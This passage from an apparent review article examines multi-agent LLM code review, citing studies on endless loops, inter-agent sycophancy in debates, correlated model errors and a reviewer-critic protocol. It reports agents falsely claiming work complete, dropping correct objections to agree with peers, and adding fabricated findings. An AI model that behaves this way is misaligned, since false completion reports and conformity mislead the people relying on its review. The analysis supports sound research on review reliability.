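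While OpenAI leans towards merging, *Adversarial Review* (2026) goes to the other extreme and ends its loop only when the reviewer finds no flaws and a second agent immediately agrees. Any discussion leads to another edit and another review. This rule makes it harder for a known flaw to slip through, but it is also the rule most likely to keep the loop running forever if the reviewer can always find something.

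### How common are endless loops?

Failure to stop is a familiar problem in systems with several agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examined 1,642 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. Repeating completed steps made up 15.7% of the failures, and not recognising when to stop made up another 12.4%. Stopping too early made up 6.2%.

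A language model sorted the recorded failures, and its labels matched those of experts fairly well (a kappa of 0.77), according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026). The percentages are shares of those failures, so they don't show how likely a particular exchange is to go on without settling.

Cemri and Pan also found that repeated review can help when it has a limit. They modified ChatDev, a framework in which agents play roles in a software company, so that review could repeat up to a fixed cut-off. ChatDev's success rate on programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. A project that prevents endless loops by allowing only one review may therefore lose some of this benefit.

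Repetition alone is also a poor sign that something has gone wrong. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in 71% of the successful runs of an investigating agent based on Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 59% of the failed ones. An author agent has good reason to rerun the tests after every edit, and a rule that stopped any repetition would interrupt that work.

Some loops come from software faults rather than argument. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) studied 944 problems that users and developers had reported in 21 open-source projects. In one project, tasks repeated in a loop and the step that should have combined their results never ran. In another, an agent ended its conversation but the program kept running. In a third, the program stopped after the first agent in a chain.

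If a faulty program lost the reviewer's approval, the result would look from outside like an endless dispute, and changing either agent's instructions would not fix it. These faults are a minority of what Rehman and colleagues found. Problems with coordination and execution made up 22.0% of the reports, or about 208. Of those, 62 concerned the handover of tasks between agents, and 40 concerned steps that ran in the wrong order or were otherwise disrupted. The remaining 106 or so covered endless loops, failures to stop, premature endings and five other kinds of problem.

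Agents can also be given too much freedom to refuse findings. *Ask Your Advisor* studied agents that could consult a stronger model, including on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from GitHub. When the agents didn't decide for themselves when to consult, many of the failed runs involved agents ignoring the advice. An author agent that ignored its reviewer in this way would settle disputes quickly, because it would never act on a finding.

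### Broken promises

When an author agent defers a finding, the exchange ends with a promise, and coding agents often break promises to each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same codebase, working in its own copy, and the two could message each other at any time. A program then merged their edits and ran the tests for both features.

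The features were always compatible, since the researchers had written a version of the code that contained them all. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features clashed, so the agents usually needed to coordinate. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Newer models have since replaced both and may cooperate better.

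Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced clashing edits but had no significant effect on success. Pairs whose first message contained a plan had clashing edits 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. The agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines but worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents carefully divided up the lines but never discussed the values their code would use.

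On 46 of the tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline was inevitable if each extra agent brought another feature, because more code had to work. But if each feature had the same independent chance of success, the two-agent result would imply rates of about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The larger drop suggests that coordination itself became harder. These agents wrote code side by side, so the result doesn't show that an extra reviewer would have the same effect.

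Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failed attempts by hand to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had clearly stated what it was doing and its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and the other 26% were failures of communication, such as unanswered questions. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported the work complete. The check was missing from the merged code, and the partner couldn't have discovered this earlier because it couldn't see the other agent's copy.

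A reviewer agent is better placed to check claims, because it can see the edited code. If the author replies that it has added a timeout, the reviewer can look for it. The reviewer can't check a promise about a later pull request in the same way. In the long conversation that Zhong and colleagues recorded, an agent promised a later pull request and then turned out to be unable to create one. Khatua and colleagues recommend commitments that the other agent can check, such as the exact definition of a function pasted into the message. For a deferred finding, this would be a backlog entry that the reviewer reads before closing the dispute.

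## Does agreement between agents show that they are right?

Agreement between an author agent and a reviewer agent is good evidence that they are right only if they would probably have disagreed had the code been wrong. They may agree on wrong code because one adopts the other's view without checking it, or because both independently overlook the same defect. In either case, the pull request ends up with an approval and no open findings, just as it would if the code were correct.

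The best evidence on how agents influence each other comes from multi-agent debates about questions with known answers. In these debates, researchers can tell whether an agent's new answer is better or worse than its old one, which is rarely possible with field data on code review.

### How agents talk each other out of right answers

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested debates between three agents, using ten groupings of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each agent answered a question alone, then twice read the others' answers and reasoning and updated its own. The team drew 100 questions each from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems). They repeated the experiment five times and compared the majority answer before and after the discussion.

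Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and question set. On CommonsenseQA it fell for all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. The largest drop was on MMLU, where a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents went from 40% to 28%. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, so the fact that all ten groups got worse on CommonsenseQA is more convincing than any single group's result.

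Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. An author agent that disagrees with its only reviewer is always in that position, because there is no third agent to agree with it.

Wynn and colleagues tried to correct this with a prompt that told the agents to maximise their total payoff, with a fixed amount for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The prompt did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong, and in many cases the agents made more of them. This is probably because the prompt didn't help the agents tell which answer was right. An agent that finds a bad argument convincing will expect to earn the payoff by accepting it.

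*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of behaviour sycophancy between agents and defines it as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned job. A sycophantic debater drops a correct answer to match someone else's, and a sycophantic judge endorses a well-phrased answer without assessing it.

They tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B on CommonsenseQA and on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then looked at the debates that began with the agents disagreeing and at least one of them right. When two agents debated without a judge, 55–63% of these debates on MMLU-Pro and 80–86% on CommonsenseQA did not end with both agents right. With three agents, the ranges fell to 27–37% on MMLU-Pro and 43–52% on CommonsenseQA.

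Not all of these failures were sycophancy, because the measure also counts debates that ended with the agents still divided. The difference matters for code review because a project can refer an open disagreement to a person, but a mistake the agents agree on looks like finished work.

Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini score how much each agent merely echoed the others. Agents with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often (correlation 0.90). However, GPT-5-mini based its scores on the same dialogues in which the agents changed their answers, so the two measures are not fully independent.

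Telling agents to be less agreeable made little difference to accuracy. The team wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony. Two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA across all pairings of these prompts, and two peacemakers scored lowest. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%.

### More agreement, less accuracy

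*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with isolated self-correction, in which each agent reconsiders its own answer without seeing the others'. Teams of ten copies of one small model answered questions over three rounds. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school maths problems with large, unusual ones, and from MMLU-Hard, the paper's own selection of difficult MMLU subjects. In the table, "agreement" is the average share of the team that gave the most common answer, and "accuracy" is how often the team's vote was right.

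| Model and questions | Agreement, alone | Agreement, debate | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 73.0% | 83.5% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 81.7% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 46.5% | 67.6% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 64.0% | 79.6% | 47.7% | 45.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 55.2% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
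| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 84.1% | 83.5% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

For Qwen and Llama, debate raised agreement by 8 to 21 points while accuracy fell slightly or stayed about the same (the differences for Llama could be chance). Anyone who measured quality by agreement would have concluded that debate helped.

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three pathways to failure:

- **Sycophantic conformity.** Agents adopt whichever answer was most common in the previous round. Qwen agents did this 85.5% of the time on MMLU-Hard, although that figure includes cases in which the common answer was right.
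- **Contextual fragility.** Reading other agents' reasoning disrupts an agent's own. On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers after seeing their peers' work.
- **Consensus collapse.** The vote discards a right answer that somebody in the team has already given. At least one Ministral agent had the right answer to 53.0% of the GSM-Hard problems, but the team's vote was right on only 20.7%.

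In a third condition, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard after reading this irrelevant material and 58.8% after reading its peers' work on the actual problem. The irrelevant text may have contained useful patterns of arithmetic, but the result still gives little reason to think that reading peers' work helped. Debate also required agents to process 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as self-correction.

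### Discussion also repairs mistakes

A larger experiment from September 2026 is more favourable to debate. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) gave MMLU-Pro questions to panels of three copies of one model. Of the 6,925 debates, 6,525 used openly available models, mostly small Llama, Phi and Qwen models. In those debates, panels went from wrong to right 804 times and from a correct majority to a wrong one 251 times. Using the initial majority answer without debate would have cut accuracy by 8.5 points.

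Some of those corrections probably came from how ties were broken. When three agents give three different answers, Li and colleagues count the alphabetically first one as the majority. That answer is usually wrong, so if two agents then agree on the right answer during debate, this counts as a correction even though no majority existed beforehand. In one subset of the data, about 10% of the majority counts involved a tie.

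Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change. In 200 debates between copies of GLM-4.6, accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.5%, but the panels changed six right answers to wrong ones and corrected five wrong ones. If an evaluation of code review finds no overall effect on defects, the agents may still be introducing about as many defects as they fix.

How often agents change their answers is also a poor warning sign. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate (70.5% and 72.6%), but Llama panels lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and Sonnet panels lost only 2.2%. An author agent's acceptance rate is just as ambiguous unless someone checks how the agent responds to false findings.

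Li and colleagues disagree with Bertalanič and Fortuna about self-correction. Across 12 settings, they found that agents that revised their answers privately were 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than agents that debated, with ties counted as wrong. When they gave ties partial credit, the difference shrank to between 1.6 points in favour of debate and 0.4 points against it. This suggests that a good deal of debate's advantage comes from getting agents to settle on one answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna used ten agents, which tie less often, and broke ties using the agents' stated confidence. The two studies also used different models, so the handling of ties may not explain the whole disagreement.

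Whether debate helps also seems to depend on the task. In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, debate helped six of the ten groups on GSM8K and none on CommonsenseQA. An agent can check a maths solution line by line, but it has very little to check when a CommonsenseQA question asks whether a product that doesn't last has a reputation for "wearing out" or "falling apart". The Ministral result on GSM-Hard is a counterexample, but small models may be too unreliable at arithmetic for checking to help them much.

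### Why talk alone may change nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation of why gains and losses might cancel out. Their model of debate resembles a classic problem about drawing coloured balls from an urn:

1. Every agent has an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The share of balls in the right colour is the agent's belief in the right answer.
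2. Each agent draws an answer, with a chance that matches the mix of colours.
3. Each agent looks at all the answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each.
4. The agents draw again from their new urns, and so on.

Suppose five agents each have an urn with six right-coloured balls and four wrong ones, representing a 60% belief in the right answer. On average, three of their five answers will be right. Adding a ball for each answer then leaves nine right balls out of 15 in each urn, which is still 60%. The belief rises to 11/15, or 73%, if all five answers are right, and falls to 7/15, or 47%, if only one is. But the average over all possible rounds stays at 60%.

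Mathematicians call a sequence like this a martingale, meaning that the expected next value always equals the current one. If *p*ₜ is the belief in the right answer after round *t*, then

E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | everything up to round *t*] = *p*ₜ

The result requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief in it among the agents whose answers it sees. This holds when all the agents start out alike and see all the answers. Choi and colleagues also extend the argument to mixed groups, where a collective measure of belief stays constant on average.

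Voting does better than discussion in this model. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 68% of the time without any discussion. Discussion makes their errors less independent, which makes their votes less valuable. In experiments with five agents on seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 76.9% with a vote and 73.8% with the best form of debate. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

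The theorem is about averages, so a particular debate could still improve an answer. It also describes each agent's belief, while Li and colleagues measured the majority's answer, which can improve as a split panel settles. The agents in the theorem's model count answers but never assess reasons, so a good argument for the right answer has no more influence than a bad argument for the wrong one. If agents can recognise good arguments even slightly better than chance, discussion should help.

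### What a test changes

Two of the model's assumptions fail once an agent can run a test. In the model, agents get new information only from each other's opinions, but a test result depends on the code. Right and wrong answers also influence agents equally in the model, whereas the results of a good test tend to support the right answer.

Suppose an agent is 60% sure that the retry can charge a customer twice, and the test with a simulated payment provider reveals 90% of real double charges and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct programs. If the defect is real, seeing the test result will raise the agent's belief in it from 60% to 88% on average. If the code is correct, the result will raise the agent's belief that it is correct from 40% to 82% on average. The expected belief in the truth goes up either way, so it is no longer a martingale.

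The test has to be relevant. The author agent's original test passes whether or not the double charge exists, so its result should not change anyone's belief about the bug. A reply of "all tests pass" that doesn't name the relevant test is also little better than another opinion.

An experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests how much such evidence could help. Whenever a Qwen agent gave the right answer, they locked it in so that later discussion couldn't change it. After five rounds, average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for voting. This method can't be used on real questions, because it requires knowing the answer in advance. But a project can do something similar with code by keeping a test for each confirmed defect, so that a later argument between the agents can't undo the repair unnoticed.

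### Shared blind spots

Voting works well only if the agents make different mistakes. Agents that have never communicated can still make the same mistake, especially if they run on the same model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that in code review, without an outside statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. A reviewer from the same model family as the coding agent is then likely to find that agent's wrong assumptions reasonable. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure the size of the effect, which matters a great deal.

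The effect depends on how strongly the agents' misses are correlated. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *q* of defects, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same defects). Then

P(both miss) = *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)

To see why, we can score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has a mean of *q* and a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). The covariance of the two scores is P(both miss) − *q*², and the correlation is the covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives the formula.

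If two reviewers each miss 30% of defects and their misses are independent, they will both miss 9% of defects. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, they will both miss 21.6%, and when one misses a defect, the other has a 72% chance of missing it too. A single reviewer that misses 10% of defects would do better than the correlated pair and slightly worse than the independent pair.

A second approval is weaker evidence when the reviewers' errors are correlated. Using the same numbers, suppose 20% of changes contain a serious defect and reviewers never raise false alarms. After one approval, the chance that a defect remains is 7.0%. A second, independent approval lowers it to 2.2%, but an approval from a correlated reviewer lowers it only to 5.1%. Reading the author's explanation before the code can make this worse, because the reviewer may come to share the author's mistake.

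### How correlated are the models?

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

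Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Switching to another company's best model may therefore give less independence than one would hope.

This 60% measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, whereas the ρ in the formula measures whether they tend to be wrong on the same items, so the 60% shouldn't be used as ρ. It is more relevant to false findings, since two reviewers that are both wrong about a piece of code may report the same imaginary defect and appear to confirm each other.

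Kim and colleagues also found that when one model grades another, it tends to give too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company. Similarly, a reviewer agent that would have written the same faulty retry loop is likely to approve it.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily make their majority answer more reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

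*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the closest measurement for code. It used 150 errors planted in 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. When the same model reviewed the material in two fresh sessions, 52.2% of the errors found by either review were found by both. For reviews by different models, the overlap was 37% to 46%. Song cautions that this comparison describes the findings and does not test whether errors are correlated, and the reviewers also differed in ability.

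The same-model pair still allows a rough estimate of ρ. Two such reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors. If this figure and the 52.2% overlap describe the same pairs of reviews, each review found about 33% of the errors, and they had about 22% of the errors in common. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.5, close to the 0.6 in the example above. Some of this correlation may arise because certain errors are hard for any reviewer, human or not, to find. The estimate also relies on transcribed summaries of the same-model reviews, because the model's original output does not survive.

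### From quiz questions to code

The debate results apply best to reviews in which the agents only read and talk, because none of the debate experiments above let agents open files or run code. A review is fairly close to those conditions when the reviewer sees only the edited lines and the author answers from memory. The results apply less well when either agent can count the charges in a simulated payment.

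Coding agents may also have different information. Copies of one model that have all read the same question have no private facts to share, which is why their answers count only as votes in the urn model. An author agent that has opened the shared payment module may have evidence the reviewer lacks, and the reviewer would be right to change its mind if it can check the claim. If it can't, it faces the same problem as the debaters and may withdraw a true finding because the author sounds confident.

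Shared blind spots are probably a bigger problem in code review than in debate. A debater has to answer the question, so any difference of opinion becomes visible. But a reviewer that overlooks the double charge won't mention it, so the agents never disagree about it, and rules about how they should argue won't help them find it.

Both agents can also agree on a defect that doesn't exist, an error that the debate studies don't measure separately. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Llama-3.1-8B rejected about three quarters of correct solutions to short Python tasks when it had to give only a verdict, and more than 88% when it also had to give reasons. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer model, had a milder version of the problem. On another set of tasks, a more detailed prompt reduced the share of faulty programs it accepted from 8.5% to 5.5%, but raised the share of correct programs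 it rejected from 25.6% to 34.1%. If the author agent defers to a reviewer like this, the two will agree to repair code that was already correct.

Most of these experiments used small or older models, and stronger ones may be harder to talk out of a right answer. Li and colleagues recorded only one lost majority in 200 debates each for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors. If that continues as models improve, agents will agree more often, mostly because they are right, but a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes will be shared ones, which a second model is unlikely to catch.

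Question answering also covers only disputes with a right answer. When two agents agree that a missing timeout is a P2, or that the payment refactoring can wait, there is no answer key to check them against. Their agreement may show only that they have similar preferences, which may differ from the project's.

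## Can rules of argument prevent false agreement?

Rules of argument can probably prevent one kind of false agreement, in which an agent drops a correct objection because the other agent sounds confident. The main evidence is *Adversarial Review*, a 2026 paper by Eric Qiu of Cornell and Joyce Gill of Stanford. They had copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 write code, review it and criticise the reviews. Their first set of rules itself produced false agreement. They then revised the rules, asking agents to cite code in their objections. The revised rules scored better on one benchmark, but Qiu and Gill never tested them on writing code.

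### How the protocol works

The protocol adds a third agent, the critic, which audits the review before the author agent sees it:

1. The author agent writes a draft, which can be code or a plan, and keeps a log of how it changes.
2. The draft is now frozen. The reviewer reads it and writes a review that ends in "approve" or "needs changes".
3. A fresh copy of the model, acting as critic, reads the same draft and the review. It has to say whether every reported problem is real and whether the reviewer missed any.
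4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer writes a new review in response. The two continue until they agree, for at most five rounds.
5. The author agent edits the draft to follow the agreed review, and the process starts again on the new version.

The process ends when the reviewer finds nothing wrong and the critic agrees at once. In the tests on real software projects, it also ended after two passes over the plan and two over the code.

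Freezing the draft keeps both agents arguing about the same lines. It also lets the critic challenge a false finding before the author agent acts on it. For example, if the payment code already prevents double charges, the critic could get a finding about them withdrawn, so that the author agent doesn't rewrite a working payment call.

Qiu and Gill compared their protocol with several others, including MARS (Multi-Agent Review System), in which reviewers never talk to each other. In their five-agent version of MARS, three reviewers separately accept or reject the author's work, giving reasons and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A meta-reviewer then weighs the reasons and makes one decision, with instructions not to count votes. The original *MARS* (2025) matched the accuracy of multi-agent debate on reasoning questions while processing about half as much text. Keeping the reviewers separate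 prevents them from talking each other out of correct findings, but also from correcting each other's mistakes.

### Results on three benchmarks

The tests covered three tasks. LiveCodeBench contains standalone, contest-style programming problems, and hidden tests decide whether a solution works. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, also with hidden tests. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), agents review real pull requests, and a judge compares their comments with those that people left at the time.

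| Method | LiveCodeBench (105 problems) | SWE-PRBench (100 pull requests, F1) | SWE-bench Verified (500 issues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| Author criticises its own work | 77% | – | – |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic, first rules | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Reviewer and critic, revised rules | – | 0.533 | – |

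The paper gives conflicting results for MARS on LiveCodeBench. In its table, MARS solves 82% of all problems and 39 of the 57 labelled hard, while in its text the figures are 85% and 43. The table is probably right, because the text also gives MARS a lead of five percentage points and three hard problems over a single reviewer, and only the table's figures match that lead.

Adding a single reviewer did not improve results on LiveCodeBench. A reviewer and critic together solved about 91 problems, ten more than the single reviewer, and seven of those ten were hard. These agents judged the code by reading it, because their prompts gave them no way to run it.

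SWE-PRBench reports an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's comments that match a human comment, and recall is the share of the human comments that the agent matched. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose people left four comments on the payment change, and a reviewer agent leaves five, two of which match. Its precision is 40%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 is 0.44. A sixth comment would lower F1 to 0.40 if it matched no human comment, or raise it to 0.60 if it matched another one. F1 is therefore lower when a reviewer misses comments that people made or adds comments that match none of theirs.

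The first version of the protocol came last on this test. The same arrangement of reviewer and critic had done best at writing contest solutions, but it was worse at reviewing than a lone reviewer.

On SWE-bench Verified, the protocol solved 18 more issues than Claude Code without review, but it used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). If that ratio held for every issue, each extra solution took about as many additional tokens as 97 attempts without review. Qiu and Gill point out that no other method they tested solved more issues with fewer tokens, but that would be true of the highest-scoring method however many tokens it used.

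### How a correct objection disappeared

In one pull request, the reviewer approved the code, but the critic raised a defect that the reviewer had missed. Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand that the defect was real. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic then changed its verdict to "agree", so the final review omitted the defect. The F1 score for this pull request was 0.286, compared with 0.667 for MARS, which had reported the defect.

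The first rules made false agreement likely. The critic could only agree or disagree, the exchange could end early only if both sides agreed, and a confident reply counted as much as a line of code. As in the debate experiments, no rule helped an agent hold its position when it was the only one that was right.

The opposite failure also occurred on another pull request, where the reviewer reported one real defect and two or three doubtful ones. The critic accepted them all and added a speculative defect of its own. A later step turned each into a separate comment, and the judge ruled that three of the five were fabricated.

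For the revised rules, Qiu and Gill gave the critic three verdicts and told the reviewer how to respond to each:

- **Agree.** The reviewer keeps every finding unchanged.
- **Disagree with evidence.** The critic cites code that contradicts a finding, and the reviewer revises or drops it.
- **Disagree with a concern.** The critic doubts a finding but has no code that contradicts it. The reviewer must cite code that confirms the finding and keep it, or cite code that refutes it and drop it.

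A critic that suspects the double charge is impossible now has to say whether it has proof. If it can point to the line that sends the same key with every attempt, the reviewer should withdraw the finding. If it only thinks a payment library would normally prevent a double charge, the reviewer has to check the code and may not drop the finding just because the critic called it speculative. OpenAI's team had allowed its author agent to push back, and these verdicts add a rule about what an objection needs.

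F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested, with the same number of agents. Qiu and Gill credit the new prompt's demand for explicit, evidence-based disagreement, but the prompt also told the reviewer not to merge, drop or reword findings as the two approached agreement. That instruction alone could have raised the score by preserving comments that the old exchange would have lost. Testing each instruction separately would show which one mattered.

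The revised rules also require less evidence to add a finding than to remove one. The reviewer could previously talk the critic out of anything, but now it has to include any missed defect that the critic names, whatever the verdict. This would have kept the real defect that disappeared, but it would also have let in the critic's speculative one.

The rules also don't cover a concern that the visible code can't settle. The reviewer in this test saw only the pull request's edits. If the code that attaches the payment key is in a shared module outside those edits, the reviewer can't cite anything to confirm or refute the double charge. With a fourth verdict, "unresolved", the reviewer could pass the question to an agent that can open the module or run a test. Without that option, the reviewer may treat a weak citation as proof because it has to choose.

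### A better fix and a worse one

Two cases from SWE-bench Verified show how the exchange can affect the code. The first involved a bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. When charts share an axis, a program can hide some of the labels along it, but clearing one chart made the hidden labels reappear. The unreviewed agent and MARS both left the faulty reset in place and added code to hide the labels again, in patches of 45 and 50 lines. Both patches failed the hidden tests.

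The protocol's reviewer made the same mistake at first. The critic noticed it at once, the reviewer agreed, and the author agent changed the reset itself so it no longer discarded the settings. The patch was about 20 lines long and was the only one of the three to pass. This is what a productive argument should look like, because the objection changed the agents' view of the cause and hidden tests confirmed the result.

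It also shows that a fresh copy of a model can catch an error that another copy has just made. However, the critic may not be the only reason the error was caught. Before writing any code, the author agent had to write a plan naming the root cause, the proposed fix and the alternatives it had ruled out, and the reviewer and critic then examined the plan. Neither MARS nor the unreviewed agent had to write one, so a single agent with the same planning instructions might also have found the faulty reset.

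The second case went badly. The task was to let astropy, a Python library for astronomy, include extra header rows, such as one for units, when writing tables in a plain-text format called RST. The unreviewed agent added the option in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. Under the protocol, the reviewer asked during planning, "what if the user calls read() separately?" The critic didn't object that this was out of scope. The author agent then wrote a 32-line patch that removed a setting for where the data starts and added a new method for reading tables. This patch failed the hidden tests.

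Qiu and Gill call this scope creep and say that neither addition was required. However, astropy's maintainers made the same two kinds of change. Astropy's *Full Changelog* lists the official change under the benchmark task's number, 14182, and describes it as adding the ability to read and write such tables. The project's current module, Gibbons's *Source code for astropy.io.ascii.rst*, has a method for reading and no longer has the fixed setting. A copy of the older code hosted by DragonFly BSD has that setting.

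The reviewer's question also pointed to a real problem. The old code always started reading data at the fourth line of the table, which is correct when there is one header row. With two header rows, the fourth line is a border and the data starts on the fifth. A program that reused the old setting to read the new tables would start in the wrong place.

The agents may therefore have had a reasonable idea and carried it out badly. The paper doesn't report which test failed or why, so the extra work could have broken something in several ways. But the failure still resulted from scope growth, because the agent would not have made that mistake if it had only written tables.

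An evidence rule would not have prevented it. The reviewer could have cited the fixed setting as proof that reading would fail, and the concern would have become a confirmed finding. The agents needed to decide whether reading belonged in this change, which they couldn't settle by citing a line of code.

The prompts gave the agents little reason to raise the question. All the author agents had instructions to fix the issue described and add nothing else. The MARS reviewers also had to check for unrelated additions. The protocol's reviewer had a list that included clarity, architecture, security and testability, but not scope. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks scope. That critic would have faced a hard decision here, since the issue was a request for writing only and the maintainers chose to add reading too. It could at least have required the author agent to deliver the writing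 feature first and propose the reading feature as a separate change.

### How strong is the evidence?

The paper reports no significance tests, and some of the differences are too small to rely on. On LiveCodeBench, the protocol beat MARS by about five problems out of 105. Both methods attempted the same problems, so the evidence for the protocol would be strongest if it solved five that MARS missed and MARS solved none that it missed. Even then, if the two methods were equally good, the same method would win all five about 6% of the time.

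The ten-problem lead over a single reviewer is more convincing. It would pass the usual 5% significance threshold if the single reviewer solved no more than five problems that the protocol missed. On SWE-bench Verified, the 18-issue lead over unreviewed work would pass if the unreviewed agent solved no more than about 28 issues that the protocol failed. The 13-issue lead over MARS would pass only if MARS solved no more than about 12 issues that the protocol failed. The paper reports only totals, so readers can't check whether these conditions hold.

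The F1 scores are harder to assess because the paper doesn't report their variation between pull requests. If the standard deviation was 0.25, each average would have a standard error of 0.025. The revised protocol's lead of 0.030 over two separate reviewers could then easily be due to chance, but chance would be a less likely explanation for its gain of 0.076 over the first version.

The protocol also had advantages besides argument in these comparisons. On LiveCodeBench, it let the author agent edit its code after each new review, while the agent edited only once after hearing from one reviewer or two separate reviewers. Those additional attempts may account for some of the ten extra problems solved. A fair comparison would let a single reviewer return as often and use as many tokens as the protocol's reviewers do.

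A more serious problem is that Qiu and Gill revised the prompt after studying its failures on SWE-PRBench and then scored the new version on SWE-PRBench. The new rules may suit the quirks of those 100 pull requests or of the judge. One revision makes this less likely than dozens would, but a better test would have used some of the other 250 pull requests that Kumar released.

Qiu and Gill also did not apply the revised rules to the other two benchmarks. The scores of 87% and 75.2% both come from the version in which the critic could agree or disagree without evidence, so it is unknown whether the revised rules lead to better code. Under them, the author agent might fix more real defects, or it might receive more findings and write larger patches.

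The paper also does not count how often false agreement occurred. It describes two failures in detail and reports a higher average score. That score could have risen because the critic stopped giving up correct objections, or because the reviewer kept more of its original comments. A direct test would count the correct objections critics raised under each set of rules and measure the share that reached the final review. It would do the same for incorrect objections, because a rule that makes agents more stubborn preserves both kinds.

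### What the judge rewards

SWE-PRBench measures how closely AI review comments match human ones. Its judge, GPT-5.2, marks a comment as confirmed if it raises the same underlying issue as a human comment, in the same area of the code, and calls for the same type of change. Other comments are marked as plausible if they are accurate but no person raised the issue, or as fabricated. If an AI reviewer finds a double charge that the human reviewers missed, its comment is only plausible and does not count as a match. Qiu and Gill acknowledge that the benchmark may penalise valid comments for this reason.

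The choice of pull requests adds another bias. Kumar kept only those with at least two substantial human comments, which makes sense for a study of what reviewers notice but excludes pull requests on which people had nothing to say. A reviewer therefore gets no credit for correctly approving good code, and the scores don't measure how often two agents would agree on an imaginary defect in such code.

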